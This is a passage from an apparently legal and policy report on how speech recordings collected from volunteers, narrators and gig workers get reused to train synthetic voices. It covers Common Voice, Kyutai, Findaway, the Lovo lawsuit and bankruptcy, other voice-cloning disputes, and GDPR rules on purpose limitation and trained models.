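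In the forum discussion, a longstanding volunteer who had recruited hundreds of others asked Mozilla to add a rule against cloning individual voices. The volunteer had considered the project safe because making a synthetic voice used to require a studio and hours of speech. By the time of the discussion, a few seconds of speech were enough, and some of the volunteer's friends and relatives had contributed several hours.

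Project staff closed the request, commenting that nobody can add restrictions to a Creative Commons licence, and moved the issue to the forum as a question of future policy. The volunteer pointed out that the same reasoning would undermine the ban on identifying speakers. Others disagreed about how much to restrict. One participant thought that many volunteers would gladly support synthesis, which lets blind people use computers, and distinguished training a model on many voices from copying one person's voice. Another suggested a data trust, in which speakers would choose which uses to permit.

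One discussion cannot show what most volunteers believed, but together with Mozilla's emphasis on recognition, it supports Lee and colleagues' view more than Porada and colleagues'. The volunteers agreed to broad reuse of their recordings, but there is little sign that Mozilla asked them to think about generated speech in their voices.

The ban on identifying speakers does little to fill this gap. In another forum discussion, *Speaker IDs for Speaker Identification Model*, a member of the Common Voice team encouraged developers to read the ban as also ruling out systems that recognise individual contributors. Even on that reading, a developer can clone a voice without trying to find out whose it is. A colleague of the speaker might then recognise it by chance.

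Common Voice also makes it easy to collect one person's recordings. Every clip carries a code for the volunteer's account, so a developer can find all of that account's clips without knowing a name. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) contains 3,766 hours of English from 99,724 speakers, an average of about 2.3 minutes each. That average is within the range for few-shot cloning, and some volunteers have recorded far more. Removing the codes would make it harder to group a volunteer's clips, but researchers need the codes to check datasets for bias.

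Since October 2025, the Mozilla Foundation has distributed Common Voice only through its Mozilla Data Collective, where developers must open an account and accept new terms. Under the collective's *Terms of Service*, developers may not try to identify contributors or use a dataset in ways its licence does not allow, although a CC0 dataset can be used for almost anything under its licence.

### Kyutai's warning about synthetic voices

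Kyutai's voice donation project also plans to publish recordings under an open licence such as CC0. It differs from Common Voice mainly in what it tells volunteers. Under the project's terms, Kyutai may use recordings and speaker embeddings to train synthesisers and to research "voice replica" technology. Kyutai warns in the terms that someone could use a donor's voice to say things the donor never said or approved, and advises anyone who objects to harmful copying not to take part.

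Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* repeats the warning and states that the organisation has limited means to enforce its rules once the dataset is public. A Kyutai donor and a Common Voice volunteer may therefore face much the same risk of voice cloning, but only the donor got a clear warning before recording.

Donors can also change their minds later, but Kyutai's terms and privacy policy differ on what happens then. In the terms, Kyutai promises to try to remove the recording from its internal databases and from any release still in preparation. In the privacy policy, it also promises to update the datasets it has already published. Neither step would recover copies that other people have downloaded.

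### When someone else licenses the voice

Audiobook narrators often have no control over who receives their recordings. Writer Beware's *Findaway Voices, Machine Learning, and the New Rights Frontier* describes a dispute over Findaway Voices, a company that produces and distributes audiobooks. Under the company's distribution agreement, authors and publishers gave Apple a free licence to use their audiobook files for machine learning. The clause appeared near the end, among the programme policies, and attracted little attention until early 2023. One author who had kept old contracts found it in a 2019 version.

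The narrators had not agreed to this licence. Those who worked through Findaway did so on a work-for-hire basis, under an agreement with the company that did not mention machine learning. Other narrators had a contract only with the author. A rights holder could opt out by writing to Findaway, but a narrator had to ask the author to do it.

It is unclear what Apple did with the files. Apple had recently released a catalogue of books with AI narration, and narrators feared that their recordings had helped train their replacements. But "machine learning" could also mean speech recognition, and Writer Beware gives no evidence that any particular narrator's voice was used to make a synthetic one.

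SAG-AFTRA met Findaway and argued that companies could not obtain such rights from an author without bargaining with the union. In February 2023, SAG-AFTRA announced that Findaway and Apple had agreed to stop all use of the files for machine learning, including files from earlier years. The announcement did not mention any models that Apple might already have trained.

In May 2023, Findaway told one author that all its audiobooks were now opted out, but did not answer when the author asked why the clause was still in its agreement. A reader reported in July that the clause had not been removed.

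The worker in the running example is in a similar position to these narrators but has less help. An author may sympathise with a narrator and agree to opt out, while a platform has a financial reason to refuse. The worker probably has no union to negotiate for them either.

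## What happened when workers sued over uses they had not agreed to?

The Findaway narrators relied on their union instead of going to court. Two American voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, a Berkeley company that sells synthetic speech by subscription, after discovering that it was offering clones of their voices to its customers. Their case produced a detailed ruling on what the law protects when a company clones a freelancer's voice, but Lovo went bankrupt before anyone decided whether it had to pay.

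### How Lovo obtained the recordings

In October 2019, a user of the freelance marketplace Fiverr offered Sage a job recording scripts. When Sage asked what they were for, the user replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only, and would "not require rights of any sort". Sage asked again whether anyone would broadcast them and got the same answer. She delivered the recordings and received $400.

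Another Fiverr user hired Lehrman in May 2020 to make recordings for "research purposes". At Lehrman's request, the client guaranteed that they would not use the scripts for anything else. Lehrman received $1,200.

According to the actors' complaint, which Judge J. Paul Oetken summarised in *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), the two clients were a Lovo employee and Tom Lee, a co-founder of the company. Both used screen names, and neither mentioned Lovo.

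In July 2023, the actors heard Lehrman's voice on a podcast he had never recorded for. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped produce the episode, confirmed that the narration was made with a paid Lovo subscription. The actors then found that Lovo was selling Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played one of Sage's original recordings alongside the clone of her voice in a pitch to investors.

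Lovo admitted to the actors' lawyers that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings, but said it had permission. It also said that sales were negligible and that it had withdrawn the voices. The actors alleged that both voices were still available and that one of them, Kyle Snow, had been the software's default.

They sued in a New York federal court in May 2024, for themselves and other people whose voices Lovo had used without permission. Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss every claim. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Oetken's ruling of 10 July 2025 therefore does not establish that Lovo broke the law.

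### A contract made in chat messages

Judge Oetken allowed the actors to sue Lovo for breach of contract because he thought their dealings with the company could form a contract. The actors had agreed to sell their recordings only if Lovo limited how it used them. Lovo's representatives accepted that condition in the Fiverr chat, and Lovo paid for the recordings.

Lovo objected that the contract was not properly in writing. Under New York's Statute of Frauds, a contract that cannot be completed within a year is void unless the party being sued, or its agent, has signed a written record of the main terms. The rule applied because Lovo's promises about use had no end date. But Oetken found that chat messages could count as the written record, since they described the recordings, the price and the limits. A screen name could count as a signature if the person using it meant to be bound. Levi,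 Feirman and Ghaemmaghami note in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* that the court gave more weight to the substance of the agreement than to formal signatures or real names.

Lovo also relied on Fiverr's terms of service, which give clients all intellectual property rights in the work they pay for. But for voice-overs, a client who pays the ordinary price gets only "basic rights", which cover any purpose except commercials and advertising spots on radio, television and the internet. Using a recording to promote a product costs extra, and Lovo conceded that it had not paid the extra charge.

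The basic rights might have allowed Lovo to train a model, since training is not advertising. But Oetken found it plausible that Lovo's chat messages had overridden those rights. Lovo had promised in the messages to use Lehrman's recordings only for academic research and Sage's only as test scripts, and neither purpose includes building a commercial voice generator. Without those messages, Lovo would have had a much better argument that it held a licence to train on the recordings.

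Oetken was willing to let a specific promise limit general terms, which could help a Neevo worker who relies on the sheet for a particular job. However, Neevo's sheet only supplements its membership agreement, whereas Lovo's representatives attached no such condition to their promises. Oetken also did not decide whether it mattered if the actors had accepted Fiverr's terms before or after the chats.

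The actors' fraud claim failed, even though they alleged that Lovo never intended to keep its promises. In New York, a company that makes a contractual promise it does not intend to keep is normally liable only for breaking the contract. Fraud damages also cover only what the victim lost, not profits they might have made. A worker who recorded because of a misleading task description could face the same obstacle, and would then need to show that the description was part of their contract.

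### New York's publicity and consumer laws

Sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law allow people to sue a business that uses their voice in the state for advertising or trade without their written consent. They can sue without having a contract with the business or a copyright in the recording. These sections were the actors' main remedy against the clones themselves.

Lovo argued that the law did not cover clones of living people. New York had added protection for digital replicas of dead people in 2021, and Lovo inferred that legislators had meant to leave out the living. Oetken rejected this argument. New York's highest court had already accepted, in a case about a video game character, that a computer-generated image could count as a living person's portrait, so he reasoned that legislators had no need to add living people. He also saw no reason to interpret "voice" more narrowly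 than "portrait".

The judge was also not persuaded that giving the clones false names, such as Kyle Snow, made the voices someone else's. The actors had provided statements from industry professionals who recognised the voices, and Lovo itself had advertised its clones as "practically indistinguishable" from real voices.

These claims must be filed within one year of first publication, and Lovo had begun using the voices well over a year before the actors sued. But publishing the material again in a new form starts a new one-year period. Oetken thought this exception could apply because Lovo's software kept producing new speech in the actors' voices. The exception matters to anyone who discovers a clone late, as Lehrman did three years after he made the recordings.

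In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (right of publicity), the law professor Rebecca Tushnet questioned how much the actors could recover. She reads New York law as covering advertising but not the product itself. If that is right, Lovo might owe damages for using the clones to promote its service, but not for the sales that caused most of the harm. She also noted a possible defence for companies that advertise a lawful product by showing what it contains.

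The worker in the running example could try to sue under the same law if the synthesiser company sold a recognisable copy of their voice in New York. The company would probably argue that the worker had consented in writing through the platform's terms. If the company had only trained a general model on thousands of speakers, and the model did not reproduce the worker's voice, the worker would have no recognisable copy to sue over.

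The actors' consumer protection claim also survived. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to the voices they generated. If New York law required the actors' consent, that promise was false, and subscribers who used the clones could be sued. Judge Oetken accepted that the actors could sue as Lovo's competitors, because the promise had helped Lovo take customers from them.

Few gig workers could do the same, because a person who reads sentences for an app usually has no voice-over business and so no customers to lose. The actors also could not base this claim on what Lovo had told them on Fiverr, since they were selling to Lovo and were not its consumers.

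### Why trademark law did not help

The actors argued that the clones would make people think the actors worked with Lovo. Celebrities can sometimes win such cases under federal trademark law, for instance when an advertiser hires a lookalike. Oetken accepted that a voice can identify a person for this purpose, even if the person is not a celebrity.

Trademark law protects signs that tell buyers where a product comes from, but Lehrman and Sage sold their voices as the product itself. Judge Oetken compared their claim to a case about a calendar with photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth. Ruth was recognisable, but the photographs showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it.

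Oetken also worried that if a voice were a trademark, an established actor could sue a newcomer who happened to sound similar but had copied nothing. The owner could also sell the trademark, and the buyer might then be able to stop the actor from using their own voice. Trademark law does not work this way, which is of some benefit to workers who sign away broad rights in a recording.

The actors also called Lovo's promise of "commercial rights" false advertising under federal law. That claim failed because the statute covers false statements about a product's nature, qualities or origin, and Oetken held that licensing status is none of these. New York's consumer law has no such limit, so the same promise could support the state claim.

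### The limits of copyright in a voice

Copyright protects a particular recording but not the voice in it. Under the US Copyright Act, the owner of a sound recording can stop others from duplicating or remixing the actual sounds, but not from making a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely.

Oetken therefore dismissed the claim that the clones infringed copyright. When a subscriber typed a new sentence and Kyle Snow spoke it, the software made a recording of words that Lehrman had never said for Lovo. Oetken treated this as imitation, like a human impression. He did not decide whether a clone that perfectly reproduced an existing recording, with the same words and sounds, would infringe. He also rejected the claim that Lovo had helped its subscribers infringe, because the actors had not shown that any subscriber copied an original recording.

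Sage could still sue over the investor pitch, in which Lovo played part of her real recording. But Tushnet noted that companies often successfully defend comparative advertising as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission.

Copyright may be even less useful to a gig worker. Lehrman and Sage plausibly still owned their recordings and had registered them with the US Copyright Office. A gig worker who has assigned the copyright to a platform has no copyright to enforce, and one who has granted a broad licence has probably permitted the copying.

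### Did training copy the recordings?

Oetken also dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its software, Genny, on the recordings. The complaint did not explain what training involved, so he could not tell what Lovo was accused of copying. He let the actors amend the complaint, and they filed a new version on 31 July 2025.

In Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), the actors' lawyers alleged that Lovo had converted the recordings, including 104 by Lehrman, into spectrograms, charts of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. A neural network then learned to match text with these charts.

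The lawyers could not inspect Lovo's software, so they described two ways it might have completed the training. In one, a second network classifies speech as real or generated, and the first network improves until the second classifies its output as real. In the other, the training procedure adjusts the model to assign the highest possible probability to the real recordings. They argued that either method would have copied the recordings hundreds of thousands of times or more. They also alleged that Lovo had built a separate network for each actor and reused the original recordings whenever it updated the voices.

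Lovo replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the actors were guessing. It also argued that making a spectrogram, which is a picture of a sound, does not copy the sound. Lovo added that any features the picture did capture, such as pitch and timbre, belonged to the voice and so had no copyright protection.

Lovo's argument about pictures is weaker than it looks, because the Copyright Act covers copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds" of a recording, and software can turn a detailed spectrogram back into audio that closely resembles the original. The actors compared the conversion to digitizing an analogue recording, which does not remove copyright protection. Lovo's objection that the actors were guessing was stronger, since they had no direct evidence of how Genny worked.

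Lovo also argued that training was fair use, citing the limits it had agreed to on Fiverr. It said training gave the recordings a new purpose, which counts in favour of fair use, because the actors had not made them for AI training. It also said training could not damage a market for the recordings, because the actors had made them only for Lovo's internal use and no such market existed.

The actors answered that the recordings and the clones had the same purpose, to provide commercial voice-overs, and that the clones took work from them. According to their brief, Lovo claimed in January 2023 that customers had created more than seven million voice-overs with Genny. The harm to the actors' careers is easy to see, but Lovo could reply that fair use concerns the market for these particular recordings, and few people would pay for old test scripts.

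In November 2025, Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* called the actors' account of training "word salad". Judge Oetken scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026, but it did not take place.

### Lovo's bankruptcy

On 27 May 2026, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets and divides the money among its creditors. Lovo told the court in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) that the filing automatically paused lawsuits against the company. Judge Oetken stayed the case the next day and postponed every deadline until further order, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026).

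Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). That liability estimate can include almost nothing for damages in the lawsuit. Lovo had advertised that it built Genny from thousands of voices. If just 1,000 of those speakers had valid claims and shared all the assets equally, each would get about $245, before the trustee's costs.

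Chapter 7 bankruptcy does not cancel a company's debts, although it usually cancels a person's. The actors could in theory still win a judgment against Lovo, but the company would have no assets left to pay it.

A bankrupt voice company's most valuable assets may include its recordings, speaker embeddings and trained models, which the trustee can try to sell. In principle, a trustee can sell only the rights the company had. If Lovo held a limited licence to Lehrman's recordings, a buyer would not acquire the right to use them for anything else. American courts also generally require the copyright owner's consent before a company can transfer a non-exclusive licence. Neon's users agree in advance that its licence is transferable, which would make it much easier to sell.

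It is less clear what happens to a model. No court had decided whether Lovo's training was unlawful, so no order required anyone to delete Genny or the two clones. A purchaser could put them back on sale, but it would then be using the actors' voices itself, and the actors could bring a new publicity claim against it. The pause protects Lovo and its property but does not excuse another company's later use of the voices.

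The Bankruptcy Code's privacy rule was written for customers and probably does not protect workers who sell recordings to a company. Under the rule, if a company has promised not to pass on personal information, the trustee must keep that promise or get the court's approval, after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise. The rule covers information that people provide when they obtain a product or service for personal, family or household use, which workers selling recordings are not doing.

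Even customers may get limited help from it. Character.AI, a chatbot company, filed in October 2026 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to keep operating. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it announced plans to sell substantially all its assets. A Justice Department official, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for a privacy ombudsman. The company answered that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not insist on one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community.

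The states also set nine conditions for the treatment of user data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the company's 48-page draft contract. The winning bidder offered $24.7 million for the platform, its models and 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The states were still objecting in early December, ahead of a court hearing. Gig workers whose recordings came up for sale would be fewer and less visible than these users, and state officials might never hear of them.

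### Similar disputes over reused voices

A voice actress in China won a case that resembles the running example more closely than the Lovo case does. She had recorded audio for a media company, which owned the copyright. The media company licensed the recordings to a software company that had no contract with her, and the software company used them to make a synthetic voice. Other businesses resold the voice, and it reached the public in an app.

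In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in her favour. China's Civil Code protects a person's voice much as it protects their likeness, and the court held that this protection extends to a synthetic voice if people can recognise the speaker from its tone, intonation and pronunciation. It also held that owning the copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others make an AI version of the speaker's voice. The media company and the software company had to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The businesses further along the chain owed no damages because the court found them not at fault.

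Under this reasoning, owning the recordings would not entitle the platform in the running example to let the synthesiser company clone the worker's voice. The worker would still need to show that people could recognise their voice in the clone. American and European courts do not have to follow the ruling. A platform could also try to avoid the problem by asking for permission to clone in its terms.

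Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, sued TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in New York in May 2021 after recognising her voice in the app's text-to-speech feature. She had recorded thousands of sentences in 2018 for a Chinese research institute, which she understood would use them for translation. TikTok soon replaced the voice, and the parties settled that year on undisclosed terms. The court therefore never ruled on whether a purpose agreed with the institute could bind a company that obtained the voice later.

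In *Vacker v. ElevenLabs*, the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett alleged that ElevenLabs, a speech synthesis company, had used their audiobooks to make two of its standard voices. They had no agreement with the company, so they could not sue for breach of contract and relied on publicity and copyright laws instead. The parties settled in August 2025 without a ruling on whether the company had done anything wrong.

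Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice-over artist, had a contract with ReadSpeaker, a text-to-speech company, but they disagreed about what it allowed. She made the recordings in 2021 and said she had understood that they were for accessibility and online learning. In 2025, she learned that the train operator ScotRail was using a synthetic version of her voice for announcements. ReadSpeaker said it had already dealt with her concerns. ScotRail later decided to replace the voice, after the dispute had attracted a good deal of publicity, which a worker with an unknown voice and no union could not count on.

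Some newer cases involve much larger companies. In October 2026, a California judge allowed former radio host David Greene to continue a lawsuit over a voice in Google's NotebookLM software (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). Book narrators and others have also sued Google and Meta, and both companies have asked federal judges to dismiss the cases (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). Some of the 2026 lawsuits over voice data rely on Illinois biometric law.

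In the American and Scottish disputes, Lehrman and Sage had the clearest evidence of what they had agreed to, because they had asked directly how their recordings would be used before handing them over, and the company that later made the clones had answered in writing. Potter and Standing could describe what they had understood, which a company can dispute more easily. The Beijing case shows that a speaker can win without a written promise about use, but only where the law protects the voice itself and people can recognise it.

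Most platform workers never have a conversation like the ones on Fiverr, and they often have nobody to ask about later uses. The worker in the running example has only the task description. A saved copy of it would be their best evidence, but they would still have to persuade a court that the platform had promised to use the recordings only as described.

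## When does data protection law allow a new use?

Suppose the worker in the running example lives in Lisbon and the platform has an office there. The task description can then limit what the platform does with the recordings, even if the description was never part of a contract. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, ties companies to the purposes for which they collect personal data. A platform cannot opt out of that rule in its terms of use, and a regulator can enforce it even if the worker doesn't sue.

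Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person, which normally includes a recording of someone's voice. Most duties fall on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data. A platform that only follows a client's instructions is a "processor", and the client is the controller. But if the platform licenses the recordings to someone else on its own account, it becomes a controller too. A synthesiser company that trains its own model is also a controller.

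### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, companies must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. This rule is called purpose limitation. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, treats the rule as a compromise that lets people rely on what a company told them and leaves the company some freedom to find new uses for its data. The opinion concerns an older directive, but the GDPR kept the rule's wording almost unchanged.

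Article 6(4) gives a company three ways to justify a new purpose. It can ask the person for consent. It can rely on a law that permits the use for an important public interest such as crime prevention, which is no help to a company selling speech data. Or it can show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, taking into account, among other things:

- any link between the two purposes;
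- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the company;
- the nature of the data, especially whether it belongs to a specially protected category;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

The GDPR does not specify how much weight each factor carries. The EU's Court of Justice gave some guidance in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer data into a test database after a technical fault. The court looked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and asked whether the new use departed from what customers could legitimately expect. It accepted that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose, since errors in the database might disrupt the service customers had paid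 for. The platform in the running example has a harder case to make, because it gives the recordings to another company for a product the worker never asked for.

### From recogniser to synthesiser

The platform would argue that the two purposes are closely linked because the same recordings can train both kinds of model. The worker would reply that only a synthesiser reproduces what makes a voice distinctive. The platform's argument is stronger if the task description referred to speech technology in general.

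On context, Recital 50 of the GDPR refers to people's reasonable expectations, based on their relationship with the company. Someone who joins a data platform presumably knows that it supplies data to other businesses. They might not be surprised if another speech recognition company bought their recordings, but a synthetic voice made from them would be a bigger surprise. Hogan Lovells' *Compatibility test* describes the rule's aim as preventing uses that people might find "unexpected, inappropriate or otherwise objectionable". The platform could point to a clause in its terms that mentions synthesis, but the worker probably relied on the much shorter task description.

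The nature of the data counts in the worker's favour because they cannot replace their voice, even if the recordings are not in a specially protected category.

The consequences for the worker depend on what the buyer makes. The worker may never notice any effect from a general model, but they could lose voice work to a clone of their voice, or someone could use that clone in an advertisement or a fraudulent phone call.

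Replacing a worker's name with a code is a weak safeguard because it does little to disguise the voice. A contractual limit, such as Defined.ai's ban on recognisable output, would do more to support the platform's case for a new use, particularly if the platform checked that buyers complied. A right to sublicense through several tiers, like the one in Neon's terms, would weaken that case.

A platform that licensed the recordings for a clone of the worker would probably fail this test. A general model that cannot imitate any of its training speakers is a closer case, and a regulator could reasonably decide either way. The platform has the better arguments on consequences and safeguards, and the worker has the better ones on expectations and the link between the purposes.

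Even if the new purpose is compatible, Article 13(3) requires the platform to tell the worker about it before using the data for that purpose. Article 14 separately requires the buyer to tell the worker who it is, where it got the data and how it will use the data, normally within a month. The buyer may be excused if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but even a buyer that holds only coded recordings could ask the platform to forward a message through its app. Where the GDPR applies, Kled's promise never to name its buyers without a court order would be hard to reconcile with the buyer's duty to identify itself.

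The synthesiser company might instead argue that its training counts as research. Article 5(1)(b) treats later use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are suitable safeguards. PANELFIT's *Purpose compatibility*, part of a set of guidelines on the GDPR, notes that lawyers still debate whether the five factors also apply to research. The GDPR's preamble interprets research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A university study of how listeners perceive synthetic speech would easily qualify as research, but a company training a product for sale would have a much weaker claim.

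### Is "to develop AI" a specific purpose?

A platform could try to avoid the compatibility test by defining its original purpose so broadly that speech synthesis would not count as a new use. For example, if the worker had agreed to recordings "to develop AI", the platform could argue that this purpose already covered speech synthesis.

Regulators are unlikely to accept "to develop AI" as a specific enough purpose. The Article 29 Working Party considered phrases such as "marketing purposes" and "future research" usually too vague without more detail. "To develop AI" is at least as vague, since it covers transcription, voice cloning, emotion detection and speaker identification.

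In 2024 guidance on AI, CNIL, the French data protection authority, accepts that a developer may not yet know every use of a general-purpose system. The developer must still state what type of system it is building and what that system could technically do. CNIL gives "development of a generative AI" as an example of a purpose that is not specific enough. By that standard, a platform would at least have to say that it was collecting speech to train models that generate speech.

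The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, replaced the Working Party in 2018. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) takes a similar position on a related question about AI models. Companies that rely on their "legitimate interest" in using data must state that interest clearly and precisely, and it must be real, not speculative. The EDPB gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users, which specifies both a product and its function.

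Collecting data for an unspecified purpose is itself a breach, so a vague purpose does not give the platform more freedom to reuse the data. Recital 50 also assumes that the original collection was lawful before the platform considers whether a new use is compatible.

However, a platform can satisfy these regulators by stating its purposes more explicitly. If the task description had said "to train speech recognition and speech synthesis models, which we will license to other companies", synthesis would be part of the original purpose and the platform would not need the compatibility test. Purpose limitation would then have given the worker a warning and a chance to refuse, but no control over the price or the buyer.

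### Which legal basis covers a resale?

A company also needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Article 6(1) lists six, and the most relevant here are consent, contract and legitimate interests.

Consent has to be specific, so consent to training a recogniser does not cover training a synthesiser. Workers can also withdraw consent, which makes it unattractive to a platform that has promised buyers a stable dataset. It is also uncertain whether someone who needs the work can consent freely.

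Neevo relies on its contract with workers instead. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned, and the Court of Justice interprets "necessary" strictly. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to what the contract promises that person, and that mentioning the processing in the contract is not enough.

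The platform in the running example needs the recordings to check that the worker read the sentences correctly and to pay for them. It can also make a reasonable case for delivering them to the client whose order created the job. Licensing them to the synthesiser company as well is harder to justify, because the worker has already done the job and been paid, and neither side needed that licence to meet its obligations.

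Gig workers are paid specifically for data, whereas Meta's users joined a social network and supplied data along the way. This difference may justify a platform in acquiring the recordings and keeping them for a time, but it does not show that every later sale is indispensable to the worker's contract. The buyer's position is weaker still because it has no contract with the worker.

Buyers are therefore likely to rely on legitimate interests. Under the EDPB's three-step test, the company must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

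Making synthetic voices is a lawful business, so the synthesiser company should pass the first step. At the second, a regulator would ask whether the company could have achieved the same result less intrusively. It might have been able to buy recordings from people who knew they were training a synthetic voice, such as those who work with The Recording Club. Higher cost alone may not justify using the worker's recordings instead.

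The third step considers many of the same factors as the compatibility test. The EDPB tells regulators to consider the source of the data, the person's relationship with the company, what the person knew and what else the model might be used for. A worker who has never heard of the synthesiser company would have a strong case against the use. The company could strengthen its own case by adding protections beyond those the law requires, such as technical limits on imitating the people whose voices were used in training.

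A legal basis and a compatible purpose are separate requirements. The Working Party stated that a company cannot make an incompatible use lawful simply by finding a new legal basis for it, although the GDPR now allows such a use with fresh consent. Whether a compatible use needs a separate legal basis is less settled. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, stresses that the compatibility test is not itself a legal basis, but Recital 50 suggests that a company needs no separate basis if the new purpose is compatible. The platform could use that argument for its own reuse of the recordings, but the synthesiser company is a different controller and would be unwise to depend on it.

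### When a voice is specially protected

Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include health data, political opinions and "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Whether a voice recording belongs to the last category depends on what a company does with it.

Article 4(14) defines biometric data as the result of specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. Under the preamble, an ordinary photograph is not biometric data until someone processes it with technical means that allow identification. By the same reasoning, an audio file of the worker reading sentences is personal data but not yet biometric data. A speaker embedding computed from the file may well be biometric data, since verification software can use it to recognise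 the worker.

Article 9 covers biometric data only when it is processed to identify someone. A platform that compares voice embeddings to catch workers who open several accounts is identifying people, so Article 9 applies. A synthesiser company that computes the same embeddings to reproduce a voice can argue that it is not trying to identify anyone. The literal wording supports the company, even though the embeddings could later be used for identification and a cloned voice could harm the worker more than a check for duplicate accounts.

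The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants describe voice data as inherently biometric, but apply Article 9 on this ground only when a company uses the data to identify someone. ParsVoice's developers grouped unnamed clips by narrator, which falls somewhere between identifying speakers and not identifying them.

If Article 9 applies, neither a contract nor legitimate interests will be enough. The platform would normally need the worker's explicit consent, because the other exceptions, such as medical care, rarely fit a commercial speech dataset.

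The words spoken in a recording can also reveal sensitive information. Luel offers conversations between patients and doctors, and people who sell their phone calls may discuss an illness or a trade union. The EDPB's opinion cites a Court of Justice ruling that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under Article 9. A platform that gives workers prepared sentences largely avoids this problem.

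### Does a trained model still contain personal data?

If the synthesiser company deletes the worker's recordings after training, it may claim that the GDPR no longer applies to the model. The claim's validity depends on whether anyone could still extract information about the worker from the model.

The EDPB explicitly says that a generative model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice is not anonymous, because it is designed to provide information about that person. A company that trained such a model on the worker's two hours of recordings would therefore need a legal basis to keep, run or sell it, even after deleting every audio file.

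For other models, a company that claims its model is anonymous must show that the chance of extracting personal data about the people in the training set is insignificant, and that the chance of obtaining it by using the model, on purpose or by accident, is too. Regulators consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These include membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular person.

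The EDPB observes that models usually contain no separate records of individuals, only numbers that describe patterns across the training data. Synthesisers such as Deep Voice 2 are an exception because they store an embedding for each training speaker. Such a model would be hard to call anonymous with those embeddings in place, and perhaps even after the company removed them.

A zero-shot model imitates the voice in a clip the customer supplies, and the customer's use of that clip raises separate data protection questions. If the model could imitate the worker equally well without the worker's recordings in its training data, the imitation does not show that the model holds personal data about the worker. Evidence that the model imitates its training speakers better than other speakers would help the worker more.

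If a company trained a model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, so the earlier breach should not affect that operation. The regulator could still penalise the company for the training. If the model retains personal data and the same company continues to use it, regulators must decide case by case how far the breach makes the later use unlawful.

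Another business that deploys such a model should first appropriately assess whether the developer trained it lawfully, including where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. An advertising agency that rented the worker's clone could not just assume that the synthesiser company had permission. The EDPB's opinions guide national regulators, but courts may disagree with those opinions.

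### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of the proposed changes to the GDPR had become law by early December 2026. A separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July.

The Commission wanted the GDPR to recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have had to show that the processing was necessary, balance their interests against people's rights and offer an unconditional right to object. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information about a person would not count as personal data for a company that could not identify them.

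National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted both ideas at first. A draft from April 2026 rejected the AI clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The May draft still left it out, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported. But on 21 October, the Council agreed on a negotiating position that restored the clause. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

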